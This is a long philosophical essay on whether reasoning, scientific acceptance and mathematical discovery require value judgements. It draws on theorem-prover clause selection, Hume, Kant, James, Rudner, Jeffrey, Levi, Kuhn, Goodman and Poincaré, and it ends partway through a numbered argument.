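# Emotion, aesthetic judgement and reasoning, and whether an intelligence could be free of value judgements

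## What it would mean to think without value judgements

A value judgement is a judgement that something is good or bad, better or worse, beautiful, or worth doing. Some philosophers, psychologists and mathematicians have argued that no one can reason by logic alone, without such judgements. A proof is valid whether or not anyone likes it, but a reasoner also has to decide what to think about, which conclusions to draw and when to stop, and on their view making those decisions is already a way of valuing. If they are right, no intelligence, human or machine, can be free of value judgements.

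Suppose someone looks out of the window and believes that it is raining. It follows that it is raining or it is Tuesday, that it is raining or the moon is green, and so on without end. These inferences are all valid, meaning that the conclusion cannot be false if the premise is true. But no rule of logic determines which of them to draw, or whether to draw any. A person could spend the afternoon deriving them without making a mistake or learning anything useful.

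In *Logic and Reasoning*, the philosopher Gilbert Harman (1984) distinguished logic from reasoning. Logic, as he described it, concerns which statements imply which others. Reasoning is a procedure for changing one's beliefs, both by adding them and by giving them up. Modus ponens, the rule that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", does not oblige a person who believes the first two to believe the third. If q is absurd, it may be more sensible to give up p or the conditional. If q is trivial, there may be no point in adding it, because a finite mind should not clutter itself with trivial beliefs.

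The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* gives a natural reply. True beliefs have true consequences, and an inconsistent set of beliefs must contain a falsehood, so anyone who wants an accurate picture of the world has reason to care about consequence and consistency. This is fair, but it assumes a reasoner who wants accuracy, and it gives no way to choose among the endless truths about rain and Tuesdays.

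### The argument in four steps

From here an argument runs to the conclusion that thinking requires value judgements:

1. Reasoning must select. More follows from any belief than anyone could think through, so a reasoner takes up some thoughts and leaves others.
2. Selecting needs a ranking. To take up one thought and not another, the reasoner must place it higher in some order.
3. A ranking is a valuation. To place one thought above another is to treat it as better, at least for the purpose in hand.
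4. A valuation is a value judgement. To treat a thought as better is to judge that it is better.

"Valuation" here means any process that ranks options, thoughts or objects as better or worse. The definition is deliberately minimal and doesn't require anyone to feel or assert anything.

The claim that reasoning must select is the hardest to deny. Harman's absurd q is a problem even for a reasoner with endless memory and speed, which could otherwise believe every consequence of its beliefs at once without choosing among them. Logic shows that p, "if p then q" and the denial of q cannot all be true, but it does not show which one to drop, and unlimited memory does not help with that choice.

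A program that only draws conclusions makes it easier to check whether selection needs a ranking. Vampire, which searches for proofs, is one such program. To prove a statement, it assumes the statement is false, adds that assumption to the axioms, breaks everything into simple statements called clauses, and combines clauses until it finds a contradiction. Suda explains in *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) that the program keeps one store of clauses it has already combined with each other and another of clauses still waiting. At each turn it moves one waiting clause to the first store, combines it with the clauses there, and adds the results to the waiting store. It can generate thousands to millions of clauses within seconds. According to *Some Experiments with Twee-Style Goal-Directedness* (2026), specialists generally regard the order in which clauses are selected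 as the most important choice in such programs.

The simplest policy is to always take the oldest clause, much as a post office serves customers in the order they arrive, without ranking them by merit. Selection by age is also fair in the technical sense that no clause waits forever, so the program will not miss a proof by neglecting one. Selection therefore does not strictly require ranking clauses as better or worse.

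Ranking clauses speeds up the search for a proof. Small clauses are more promising than large ones, partly because the contradiction that ends the proof is the smallest possible clause. *Improving ENIGMA-Style Clause Selection While Learning From History* (2021) describes one successful recipe, which selects ten clauses by size for every one it selects by age.

Suda replaced that recipe with a learned score. After each successful proof, the training procedure gives a reward of 1 to every waiting clause that ended up in the proof and 0 to the rest. (A reward is a number that measures how well a learning system has done.) A neural network then adjusts its scores so that clauses like the useful ones score higher. Only the differences between scores matter. If clause C scores d points more than clause D, the training treats C as e^d times as likely to be the next pick.

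Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, compared Vampire's ordinary ranking with a learned one, allowing about twelve seconds per problem. On a standard library of 15,500 problems, which also served as the training set, Vampire solved 8,511 with the ordinary ranking and 10,864 with the learned one. On 5,000 unseen problems from another library, the number solved rose from 1,543 to 3,101. These figures don't show how Vampire would perform without any ranking, but the order evidently matters a lot. A network trained on one collection usually did worse on the others than the ordinary ranking did, although training on all the collections together largely fixed this. Chvalovský and colleagues suspect that the networks mostly learned to handle the way each collection encodes its problems.

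Such a score forecasts which clauses will turn out useful. It is also a valuation in the thin sense, because the program acts on it, taking the clause with the better score before the others.

### From valuation to value judgement

The last step is much less secure. Someone who judges that a line of thought is worth pursuing makes a claim, which can be mistaken and which they or others can come to doubt or dispute. Vampire has no concept of worth, so it can't make such a claim. Suda even designed his version so that a clause keeps the same score throughout a run, however the search is going.

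A philosopher who defines mental states by their function might answer that a state which ranks a thought as promising, came from experience and steers the search does everything a judgement does, and so is one. Animals make this answer harder to accept. Mice feel fear, and to fear something is to treat it as bad, but it is far from clear that a mouse has the concept of danger it would need to judge that the cat is dangerous. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports this as the main objection to theories on which emotions are judgements. If the objection holds, valuation without judgement is common in nature and not peculiar to software. The four-step argument therefore needs a further premise about what judging is, and philosophers do not agree on one.

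Another argument that all thinking involves judgement starts from the view, held by some philosophers, that logic is to thought what the rules of chess are to chess. On this view, a creature that never acknowledged any inference as a mistake would not be thinking at all, and every thinker has at least the capacity to recognise its own logical errors. But even if the view is correct, it shows only that every thinker has a standard of correct inference. Such a standard is very different from a view about what is beautiful or morally good, and it does not help a thinker choose among the valid inferences about rain.

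The argument can also mistake what the reasoner has to value. The philosopher Jane Friedman took Harman's advice about clutter to mean that what a person ought to believe depends partly on her interests. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) argues against this with the example of someone who has good evidence that it will rain, and that if it rains her neighbour will take an umbrella to work. She has no interest in the neighbour's umbrella, but if the question happens to cross her mind, she does nothing wrong by answering yes, though she might deserve criticism for dwelling on it. Balcerak Jackson and colleagues conclude that a rule against clutter, if there is one, governs which questions to ask and not how to answer them. Their example is persuasive, and it limits what the need for selection can prove, because a reasoner may have to value some questions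 above others and still answer each on the evidence alone.

### Free of feeling, of goals, or of ranking

"Free of value judgements" can mean several things. A thinker might feel no emotion. It might have no moral views and no final goals (things it wants for their own sake). Or it might not rank its thoughts at all, which is far more drastic.

The theorem prover Vampire has no feelings or moral views, so it is free of value judgements in those senses, but not in the sense of ranking things, because it ranks millions of clauses. It is harder to say whether it has a final goal. Everything it does tends towards deriving a contradiction, but its designers chose that target, and "wanting" may be the wrong word for the way a program pursues it.

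People who argue that thinking requires values often show that it requires selection, then simply assert that it requires feeling. *A Puzzle About Emotional Robots*, an essay from the Institute of Art and Ideas, a British philosophy organisation, does this with the example of a shopper who can buy the same loaf for £1 in one shop or £2 in another. The choice looks easy until the shopper considers, for example, that the cheap shop treats its workers badly, that an ex-partner may be in the expensive one, and that the walk is steep but good exercise. The essay argues that a purely rational robot would deliberate for ever, so a robot that acts outside isolated settings with few options must have emotions. The premise is reasonable and touches on what philosophers call the frame problem, the difficulty of knowing what is relevant without examining everything. But the conclusion does not follow,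 because emotion is not the only thing that can cut deliberation short. The theorem prover Vampire, for instance, stops when it reaches a limit on processor instructions. A shopper who relied only on a time limit would choose badly, and perhaps only something like emotion would make a good shopper, but showing that would take evidence about how well the alternatives work.

### What an emotion is

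An emotion, such as fear or curiosity, is a state that combines an appraisal, bodily changes or feelings, and a pull on attention and action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of a hiker who meets a grizzly bear. She appraises the bear as dangerous, her heart speeds up, she has an unpleasant feeling, her jaw drops, she tends to flee, and her attention fixes on the animal. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion feels, so her fear has negative valence, while joy would have positive valence. The bear has also gained salience, meaning that it stands out more and draws her attention.

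Theorists disagree about which of these parts makes the state an emotion. William James held in 1884 that an emotion is the feeling of one's own bodily changes. Critics object that the hiker's fear is about the bear, not her pulse. Others hold that emotions are evaluations. In the strongest version of this view, defended by Martha Nussbaum and Robert Solomon, to fear something is to judge it dangerous. Besides the trouble with mice, this doesn't easily explain why people go on fearing what they sincerely judge to be harmless, so some philosophers liken emotions to perceptions of value instead. Still others, such as the psychologist Nico Frijda, treat emotions as motivations, or states of readiness for action. Regret and relief fit that account badly, since they are often about past things that no action can change.

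The choice of theory affects what "thinking without emotion" excludes. If emotions are bodily feelings, Vampire plainly has none. If they are at bottom evaluations, ranking its thoughts may still not be enough to give a system emotions. Theorists who identify emotions with judgements admit that a person can coldly judge something dangerous, and they add a feeling or a motivation to distinguish emotion from such a judgement.

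Some of the values used in reasoning have no obvious tie to feeling. Epistemic values are the values of inquiry itself, and include truth, accuracy, simplicity and explanatory power. Harman relies on such values in his account of inference, where a reasoner should change her beliefs no more than she has reason to and should try to leave less unexplained. He lists the satisfaction of one's desires alongside these, though it is not an epistemic value.

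### Hume on reason and passion

The best-known source of the idea that reason depends on something else is *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argued that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It shows how things are connected, especially as causes and effects, but this knowledge moves a person only if she already cares about one of those things. A merchant, for example, adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts and go to market. Reason can correct a passion that rests on a false belief, as when a man stops longing for a fruit because he learns that it tastes bad, and it can show that the chosen means will fail. But it cannot supply the goal, so Hume concluded that reason is, and ought only to be, "the slave of the passions".

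People often act coolly, on what feels like reason. Hume explained this by "calm passions", such as kindness to children or the general appetite for good, which disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reason. This explanation makes his view hard to refute, because any cool motive can count as a calm passion. It also means that a passion in Hume's sense need not involve much feeling.

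All of this concerns action, and drawing a conclusion is not obviously an action. Hume observed that reason "scarce ever conveys any pleasure or uneasiness". His definition of the will suggests the further argument needed to extend his claim to pure thought, because it includes knowingly giving rise to a "new perception of our mind" as well as moving the body. If turning one's mind to a problem is an action, reason alone cannot make one do it. This argument covers deliberate inquiry, but much inference is involuntary. In *Of the causes of belief*, Hume described a traveller who stops at a river because the thought of water brings the thought of sinking before he has time to reflect.

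In the same passage Hume wrote that we must follow "our taste and sentiment" in philosophy as well as in poetry and music, and that when we prefer one set of arguments to another, we decide from feeling. This supports the thesis less than it seems to, because by feeling he meant the force with which an idea strikes the mind after long custom, and a thought can have that force without seeming good in any way. He was also writing about probable reasoning, not proof.

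Hume came closer to the four-step argument when he discussed curiosity. He noted that one can multiply algebraic problems to infinity, but few mathematicians enjoy doing so, and they turn to what is more useful and important. The importance need not matter to them personally. In Hume's example, a rich man who has no need of the meat still enjoys shooting partridges but not crows, because the thought of a use holds his attention. This is a plausible description of human beings, but it does not show that every possible reasoner must choose its problems through pleasure.

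### Kant on the judgement of taste

An aesthetic judgement is a judgement of beauty, elegance or ugliness. Immanuel Kant gave the classic account of it in 1790, under the name "judgement of taste". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003), Kant's account sets two conditions. The judgement must rest on a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, unlike an ordinary factual judgement, and the person making it must claim that everyone ought to agree. Someone who calls a poem beautiful thinks that others ought to find it so, whereas someone who likes Canary wine does not think that people who dislike it are mistaken. Some experimental philosophers doubt, on the basis of questionnaires, that ordinary people make this claim. *Aesthetic Judgment* replies that people often misdescribe their own practice, and that professed sceptics go on judging music and furniture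 as if their judgements could be correct.

Kant's contrast illustrates the step from valuation to value judgement. The wine drinker ranks one drink above another, and feels that preference, without making a claim that anyone else could dispute, whereas calling something beautiful adds such a claim.

Kant also held that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it neither arises from a desire nor produces one by itself. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a sense of beauty directs thinking. If Kant is right, enjoying the elegance of an argument does not by itself give a mathematician a motive to pursue it. She needs some other wish, such as the wish to find a proof, and a reason to take elegance as a sign that she is close to one.

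## 1896 to 1977: whether accepting a claim requires a value judgement

Several philosophers have argued that answering a question involves a value judgement, as choosing which question to ask does. The woman who wonders whether her neighbour will take an umbrella to work has a question that seems answerable on the evidence alone. Yet if the forecast gives an 80 per cent chance of rain, she still has to decide whether to believe that it will rain or to leave the matter open, and these philosophers hold that the decision depends on a value judgement as well as the probability.

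### Believing truth and avoiding error

In an early essay, William James observed that people feel nothing in particular while a thought runs smoothly, and feel distress when something obstructs it. Once the obstruction is gone, the thought seems sufficient and in no need of explanation. He called this feeling the "sentiment of rationality". Charles Peirce similarly described doubt as an irritation that inquiry removes. James's sentiment may well be what stops most people from thinking further, but a mistaken thought that runs smoothly can produce it too.

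In *The Will to Believe*, a lecture of 1896, James wrote that certainty feels like "a bell that strikes twelve", but that false beliefs can produce the same feeling. Nearly every belief therefore carries a risk of error, and James distinguished two aims in forming one: "Believe truth! Shun error!" Someone who believed nothing would avoid every error but miss every truth, while someone who believed everything would accept every truth and every error. Everyone else has to balance the two aims, and logic does not determine how much weight to give each.

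The mathematician W. K. Clifford had given extreme weight to avoiding error, declaring it wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. James replied that this rule expresses a private horror of being duped. He compared Clifford to a general who tells his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a wound. James shared the horror but thought worse things could happen. He concluded that any view about the relative importance of truth and error comes from "our passional life".

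Later philosophers put the two aims into numbers. In the set-up that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* describes, a true belief scores R (for "right") and a false one scores −W (for "wrong"). Let leaving the question open score 0. If a claim has probability p, believing it has an expected score of pR − (1 − p)W. This is above 0 when pR is greater than (1 − p)W, or, rearranged, when

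p > W/(R + W).

With R = 1 and W = 3, the threshold is 3/4, so the woman with the 80 per cent forecast should believe that it will rain. If she minds errors more, she should not:

| Value of a truth (R) | Cost of an error (W) | Threshold | Expected score of believing at p = 0.8 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.6 | believe |
| 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.2 | believe |
| 1 | 9 | 0.90 | −1.0 | leave open |

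The evidence is the same in every row. As W grows without limit the threshold approaches certainty, which is roughly Clifford's position.

Consistency limits how lightly a believer can treat error. Someone who believes both that it will rain and that it will not gains R for the true belief and loses W for the false one, for a total of R − W. If W is greater than R, the total is negative and she does better to believe neither. If W is less than R, she gains by contradicting herself. So an error has to count for at least as much as a truth, but consistency doesn't determine how much more.

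The philosopher Richard Pettigrew built on this in *Jamesian Epistemology Formalised* (2015), which works out James's two commandments first for outright belief and then for credences (degrees of belief, such as 80 per cent). A later book by Pettigrew, *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality* (2022), defends permissivism, the view that people with the same evidence may rationally believe different things. The table already gives a simple case of this for outright belief. Permissivism about credences is more controversial.

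None of this shows that the weighing has to be emotional. James called it passional, but in the formula R and W are only numbers. A spam filter that deletes a message only when it is at least 99 per cent likely to be junk treats losing a real message as 99 times worse than letting an advertisement through. The filter presumably feels no dread of losing messages, though its designer may have. The formula shows that outright belief under uncertainty needs a valuation, but James needed a further argument to show that only a passion could supply one.

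James was also more cautious about science than his reputation suggests. He reserved the right to believe ahead of the evidence for what he called genuine options, where both alternatives seem really possible, the choice is unavoidable and a great deal depends on it. His main case was religion. He wrote that scientific questions can nearly always wait, and that a scientist who is merely judging should keep weighing the reasons "with an indifferent hand". In discovery, however, he thought the best investigator is eager for one answer and equally nervous about fooling himself, while a man with no interest in the result is useless. This is plausible for human beings, but James offered little evidence for it.

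### Rudner on the cost of a mistake

Half a century later, Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists can't avoid the weighing after all. ("Qua scientist" means in the role of a scientist.) He was dissatisfied with the usual arguments for this conclusion, such as the argument that scientists have to choose their problems. Opponents could easily reply that scientists choose a problem before working on it, so the values involved aren't part of scientific method. Rudner wanted to find a value judgement within the method itself.

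Rudner argued that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be, "in the typically ethical sense". Someone testing whether a drug contains a lethal dose of a poison should demand far more confidence than someone testing whether a batch of belt buckles is defective. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project physicists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had framed the question that way at all.

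He found further support in statistics. A researcher who tests a hypothesis chooses a significance level, which limits how often the test will reject the hypothesis when it is true. Levels of 5 per cent and 1 per cent are common by convention, and no theory singles them out. Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, gives an example adapted from the philosopher Heather Douglas, the best-known modern defender of Rudner's conclusion. Researchers expose 100 rats to dioxin and leave another 100 unexposed, and pathologists find tumours in 25 of the exposed rats and 15 of the others. If dioxin were harmless, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 4 per cent of the time, so the researchers reject the hypothesis that dioxin is harmless at the 5 per cent level but not at the 1 per cent level. A laxer level makes needless regulation of industry more likely,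 while a stricter one makes it more likely that the public stays exposed to a harmful chemical.

Douglas found the same choice earlier in the experiment. Some tissue samples are borderline, and a pathologist who calls them all malignant makes dioxin look more dangerous than one who calls them all benign. Henschen answers that researchers can calculate the result both ways and report the range. That would work here, but only because somebody recorded which samples were borderline.

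### Reporting probabilities instead

Scientists could avoid the value judgements involved in accepting hypotheses by not accepting any. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed that the scientist's job is to assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Designers of AI systems have since proposed machines that do only this. Jeffrey's example is a skater who is four times as confident that the ice on a lake will hold as that it will break. If an afternoon's skating is as good as a soaking is bad, the balance is 4 − 1 = 3 in favour of skating. If a soaking is five times as bad, the balance is 4 − 5 = −1 and the skater should stay ashore. The skater's values change the decision but not the confidence that the ice will hold, and nobody needs to accept that it will hold in either case.

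Jeffrey also argued that accepting hypotheses does harm. Suppose a scientist tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor wants to inoculate a child with it, and a vet wants to inoculate a pet monkey. The evidence may be good enough for the monkey but not for the child, so whichever verdict the scientist announces will be wrong for one of them. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for the vet. If the scientist reports a single probability instead, the doctor and the vet can each make their own decision. A law of physics bears on so many decisions that there is no definite amount of harm that wrongly accepting it would do.

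This seems right about the vaccine, but it matches scientific practice much less well. Jeffrey acknowledged this, noting that electrodynamics textbooks present Maxwell's equations as laws, without attaching a probability to them.

Rudner had anticipated the proposal three years earlier. He wrote that determining that a hypothesis has probability p is simply accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. If accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgement, so does determining its probability. Jeffrey answered that it is no more a scientist's job to accept hypotheses about probabilities than to accept any others, but he counted the objection among the most serious against his view.

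Douglas thinks that Jeffrey's answer leads to a regress. If the scientist does not accept that the probability is p, she must assign a probability to that claim, then a probability to the new assignment, and so on. Henschen replies that in practice the series is short. In the dioxin experiment, the probability of the hypothesis depends on some statistical assumptions, which depend on how well the researchers assigned the rats to groups and examined the tissue. The researchers roughly estimate the probability that they did both properly, and then stop. But stopping looks a lot like taking something for granted, which is what Rudner meant by acceptance.

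A better reply is that having a degree of confidence is not the same as holding a belief about it. The skater can be four times as confident that the ice will hold as that it will break, and act accordingly, without having any opinion about how confident she is. The regress begins only if every state of confidence must rest on a further judgement, and Rudner gave no reason to think that it must.

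Announcing a probability is different, because it is an action that people can perform with different aims. Suppose a forecaster receives a penalty equal to the square of the gap between her forecast and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. If her real credence in rain is 0.8, announcing q has an expected penalty of 0.8(1 − q)² + 0.2q², which is lowest when q is 0.8. Doubling the penalty for every mistake doesn't change her best forecast. But if she triples the penalty when it stays dry, because false alarms annoy her listeners, her best forecast drops to about 0.57. A forecaster can therefore be honest without judging how much a mistake matters to anyone, but she does need to aim only at accuracy, which is an epistemic value.

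Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agreed that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument but defended his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, arguing that practical constraints force them to make value judgements. For example, an adviser who may write only "likely" or "very likely" has to decide which way to err. Henschen reports that the philosopher Gerhard Schurz recommends conditional advice in such cases. If the chance of a major earthquake is 5 per cent, seismologists should tell residents to leave if being at home in an earthquake would be at least twenty times as bad as leaving unnecessarily. They should not sound the all-clear. Conditional advice keeps the seismologists' values out, though somebody still has to decide which possibilities are worth warning people about.

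### Levi on the values of inquiry

Unlike Jeffrey, Isaac Levi agreed with Rudner that scientists accept hypotheses, but he denied that the values involved have to be ethical. According to Seidenfeld, in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*, Levi held that errors in a statistical test can do purely cognitive harm, which nobody should confuse with economic, ethical or political harm. Believing that a vaccine is safe is different from injecting a child with it, so a scientist who wants only the truth about the vaccine can form the belief without considering the child.

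In *Gambling with Truth* (1967) Levi turned this into a rule. Suppose a question has k possible answers, such as which of k suspects committed a crime, and the inquirer wants both to be right and to be informed. An answer that lists all k suspects is sure to be right but adds no information, and a shorter list is more informative but riskier. Keeping a suspect on the list raises the chance of being right by that suspect's probability and lowers the information by 1/k. If information counts b times as much as truth, a suspect is worth keeping unless the probability is below b/k. Levi called b the index of boldness and let it run from 0 to 1, so that a true answer is always worth more than a false one, however informative.

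Suppose a scholar wants to know which of four monks wrote an anonymous poem, and the evidence gives the monks probabilities of 0.55, 0.23, 0.12 and 0.10. With b = 1 the cut-off is 0.25, and the scholar accepts that the first monk wrote it. With b = 0.5 the cut-off is 0.125, and the scholar concludes only that it was the first or the second. With b = 0 the scholar rules out none of the monks.

At full boldness, the rule would have the scholar believe outright that one of 100 monks wrote the poem if that monk's probability were just above 1 per cent and all the others' were just below. Seidenfeld contrasts this sharply with theories that require a high probability for acceptance. Most people would see it as a reason to be less bold, but the evidence about the monks does not determine how much less, so Levi's scholar faces the same choice as James's believer.

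According to Henschen, Levi proposed that a scientist whose result falls short of the threshold in a significance test should suspend judgement rather than accept that there is no effect. A missed discovery then isn't an error, since the scientist has asserted nothing false, and the significance level measures the scientist's caution. Henschen adds that physicists looking for a new particle have reason to be especially wary of a false discovery, because later research would build on it. He classes this as a pragmatic consideration, not a value judgement. But preferring a strict test because wasted research is bad is a value judgement, though not a moral or political one in the usual sense.

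The dispute continues. In *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* Douglas attacked the idea that scientists can keep values out of the assessment of evidence, while Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) defend it in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They argue that a significance level helps researchers decide whether an effect in the data is real, but that no one accepts a theory on that basis alone. They expect scientists who disagree about standards of evidence to converge eventually, because those scientists share the aim of truth. Bringing in social values, they argue, would encourage wishful thinking and add disagreements that are harder to resolve. These are good reasons for keeping politics out of a laboratory, but they openly rest on epistemic values, so the science that Uygun Tunç and Tunç defend is free only of social values.

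Rudner's conclusion is too strong. It holds for a scientist who gives outright verdicts that other people will act on, because someone has to weigh the harm of a wrong verdict. But it fails for a scientist who only assigns probabilities to hypotheses, as Jeffrey argued, and for one who believes a hypothesis without acting on it, as Levi argued. Jeffrey and Levi could not both be right about what scientists ought to do. Levi's scientist still has to balance truth against information. Jeffrey's scientist avoids that trade-off but needs a source for the probabilities.

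### Kuhn's five criteria

Choosing between whole theories involves more than setting a threshold. Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, had written that no proof can settle such choices, and critics accused him of reducing science to mob psychology. He answered in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, an essay in a 1977 collection, by listing five characteristics of a good theory. It should be accurate, agreeing with observation; consistent, both with itself and with other accepted theories; broad in scope, explaining more than it was designed to explain; simple; and fruitful, leading to new discoveries. He thought scientists share these criteria and still disagree, partly because each criterion is vague and partly because the criteria conflict with one another.

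Accuracy comes closest to settling the choice between theories, but Kuhn pointed out that Copernicus's sun-centred system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's earth-centred one until Kepler overhauled it, more than sixty years after Copernicus died. If only accuracy had mattered, nobody would have had a reason to do that work. In chemistry, the theory that burning things take in oxygen explained how their weight changed. The older theory, that they give off a substance called phlogiston, explained why metals resemble one another more than their ores do, so chemists had to decide which kind of accuracy mattered more.

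Consistency favoured Ptolemy, because the physics of the day, which explained falling stones and water pumps, required a stationary earth. Simplicity favoured Copernicus in only one sense. Calculating a planet's position on a given night took about as much work in either system, but to explain the broad pattern, such as why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, Copernicus needed one circle for each planet and Ptolemy needed two. Kepler and Galileo cared about this sort of simplicity, but a working astronomer, whose job was to calculate positions, had no particular reason to.

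Kuhn called the criteria values because they guide a choice without dictating it. Even if astronomers had agreed to score each theory on every criterion and add up the weighted scores, they would have had to choose the weights and decide which kind of simplicity to count. Kuhn's cases show that able scientists made such choices differently. They do not show that every way of choosing is equally good, and Kuhn denied that they did.

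Judging that one theory is better than another, all things considered, is a value judgement in the full sense, and scientists can argue about it. It is harder to say whether the judgement is purely epistemic. Longino, in *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science*, questioned the division between epistemic and non-epistemic values, on which Levi's reply to Rudner also depends. It is not obvious, for example, that a preference for simple theories has more to do with truth than with convenience.

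### Grue, and where the probabilities come from

A puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman suggests that even Jeffrey's scientist, who only reports probabilities, has not escaped value judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inductive Logic* gives a version in which an object is "grue" at a given time if it is green and the time is before 2030, or if it is blue and the time is 2030 or later. Every emerald examined so far was green and, because it was examined before 2030, also grue. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are always green" and "all emeralds are always grue" equally well, although the second hypothesis implies that every emerald will turn blue at the start of 2030.

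Nobody believes this, but the emeralds observed so far are not the reason. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, the odds between two hypotheses after an observation are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio of the observation's probability under one hypothesis to its probability under the other. Every green emerald so far was certain under both hypotheses, so the ratio is always 1. After examining a million green emeralds, a person will still hold the odds they began with, whether those were even or a million to one in favour of the green hypothesis.

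The form of the two sentences does not help either, since they differ in a single word. Objecting that "grue" mentions a date does not help, because the same objection can be made to "green". Let "bleen" mean blue before 2030 and green from then on. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", as grue before 2030 and bleen from then on.

A reasoner cannot avoid the problem by having no preferences among hypotheses, because it would then learn nothing. Suppose that each of eleven emeralds may turn out green or blue, which makes 2,048 possible sequences, and that the reasoner considers them all equally likely. After ten green emeralds, two sequences remain, one ending in green and the other in blue. These are still equally likely, so the reasoner gives the eleventh emerald a 50 per cent chance of being green, the same as at the start. To learn from the first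 ten, it would have had to consider the all-green sequence more likely than the other before seeing any emeralds.

Learning from data therefore requires a prior preference among hypotheses. Researchers in machine learning call such a preference an inductive bias, and a bias need not be a value. Someone can think one hypothesis more probable than another without thinking it better. For example, a doctor may be nearly certain that a patient has cancer and think it the worst possible answer. A creature may also expect things to stay the same colour, through instinct or habit, without judging that it ought to expect this. James would have called the grue hypothesis dead, meaning that it doesn't strike anyone as a real possibility. He thought hypotheses were dead largely because of fear, hope, prejudice and imitation, but these seem unlikely to explain why people expect emeralds to stay green.

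Simplicity is the harder case, because people both expect it and admire it. Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, objects to calling it a value. He agrees that scientists appeal to simplicity when they assess evidence, but says they do so as a means to the truth and not as an end in itself, and that the word "value" wrongly suggests they are free to choose. In his view, such an appeal is shorthand for facts about the subject being studied, and those facts are what support the conclusion. One way to apply this to a particular scientist is to ask whether she would still prefer simple theories if she learned that they usually turn out false in her field. If so, she values simplicity for its own sake; otherwise, her preference was an expectation about the world.

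Most preferences for simple theories probably contain some of each. A reasoner who notices its own bias and asks whether to keep it can't use the data to decide, because the data don't count as evidence until some bias is in place. Rudolf Carnap, who tried to build a logic of probability, treated the choice among methods of assigning probabilities as a practical decision. Jeffrey acknowledged in a footnote that Rudner's difficulty might return at this point.

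## 1908 to 1978: the claim that taste guides mathematical discovery

Scientists need values such as simplicity because the evidence doesn't settle which theory to choose. In mathematics, a correct proof is enough to establish a theorem, but several leading mathematicians of the twentieth century held that nobody could discover much without taste. Mathematical taste is the ability to tell which problems, definitions, theorems and proofs are worth having.

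The best-known case for this view comes from Henri Poincaré's *L'Invention Mathématique*, a lecture to psychologists in Paris in 1908. He began by asking why so many people fail to follow mathematics if it uses only rules of logic that every sane person accepts. A good memory could not explain why some people succeed, because his own was unremarkable. He could not add without making mistakes, and he thought he would play chess badly because he would reject a move as dangerous, then forget the danger and make it. He could follow long proofs because he had a feeling for the order of the steps.

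Poincaré argued that a mathematician invents by choosing among new combinations of known ideas. Anyone can make such combinations, but almost all of them are worthless. The valuable ones reveal connections between facts that people had thought unrelated. He added that "choose" was not quite the right word, because it suggests a shopper looking through samples one by one, whereas the worthless combinations never come to the inventor's mind.

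### The discovery of the Fuchsian functions

Poincaré's evidence was his own discovery of the Fuchsian functions around 1880. These functions repeat themselves under a family of transformations, much as a sine wave repeats after each full turn. He spent two weeks trying to prove that no such functions could exist. One evening he drank black coffee, could not sleep, and felt ideas collide until pairs of them locked together. By morning he had established that one class of the functions did exist. He then deliberately looked for a way to write them as a quotient of two series, guided by an analogy with the better-known elliptic functions.

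Next he left Caen, where he lived, for a geological excursion and forgot about mathematics. As he stepped onto an omnibus at Coutances, it struck him that the transformations he had used to define the functions were those of non-Euclidean geometry. He went on with a conversation without checking the idea, but felt perfectly certain of it, and he verified it back in Caen. Later he gave up in disgust on some questions in arithmetic and went to the seaside. On a clifftop walk there, he realised that these too were connected with non-Euclidean geometry. The solution to the last major difficulty came to him in the street during his military service.

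Poincaré thought that mathematical discoveries begin with conscious work that seems to fail. He compared ideas to the hooked atoms of Epicurus, which hang motionless on a wall until an effort of thought unhooks some of them. When the thinker turns to something else, the loosened ideas keep moving and unconsciously form many combinations, blindly. He thought that only the few that most affect the emotions become conscious. For a mathematician, these are the harmonious ones, whose parts the mind can take in as a whole without effort. Conscious work then resumes, because the unconscious supplies only a starting point and never a long calculation.

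The mathematician also has to check the idea, because the feeling of certainty can mislead. William James had warned that false beliefs can feel as certain as true ones, and Poincaré admitted that this feeling had often deceived him, especially about ideas that came to him half asleep in bed. He noticed that these false ideas would almost always have satisfied his sense of elegance if they had been true. He took this as support for his theory, since if a filter selects ideas for their beauty, the false ideas it lets through should be beautiful too.

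### A filter, and whether it is aesthetic

His argument can be set out as follows:

1. The possible combinations of ideas are too many for anyone to examine.
2. A mathematician who finds useful ones must therefore have something that selects among them before any proof.
3. Logic cannot do this, because it approves every valid step equally.
4. Unconscious combinations become conscious when they stir the emotions.
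5. In mathematics the combinations that do so are the beautiful ones, which are also the useful ones.

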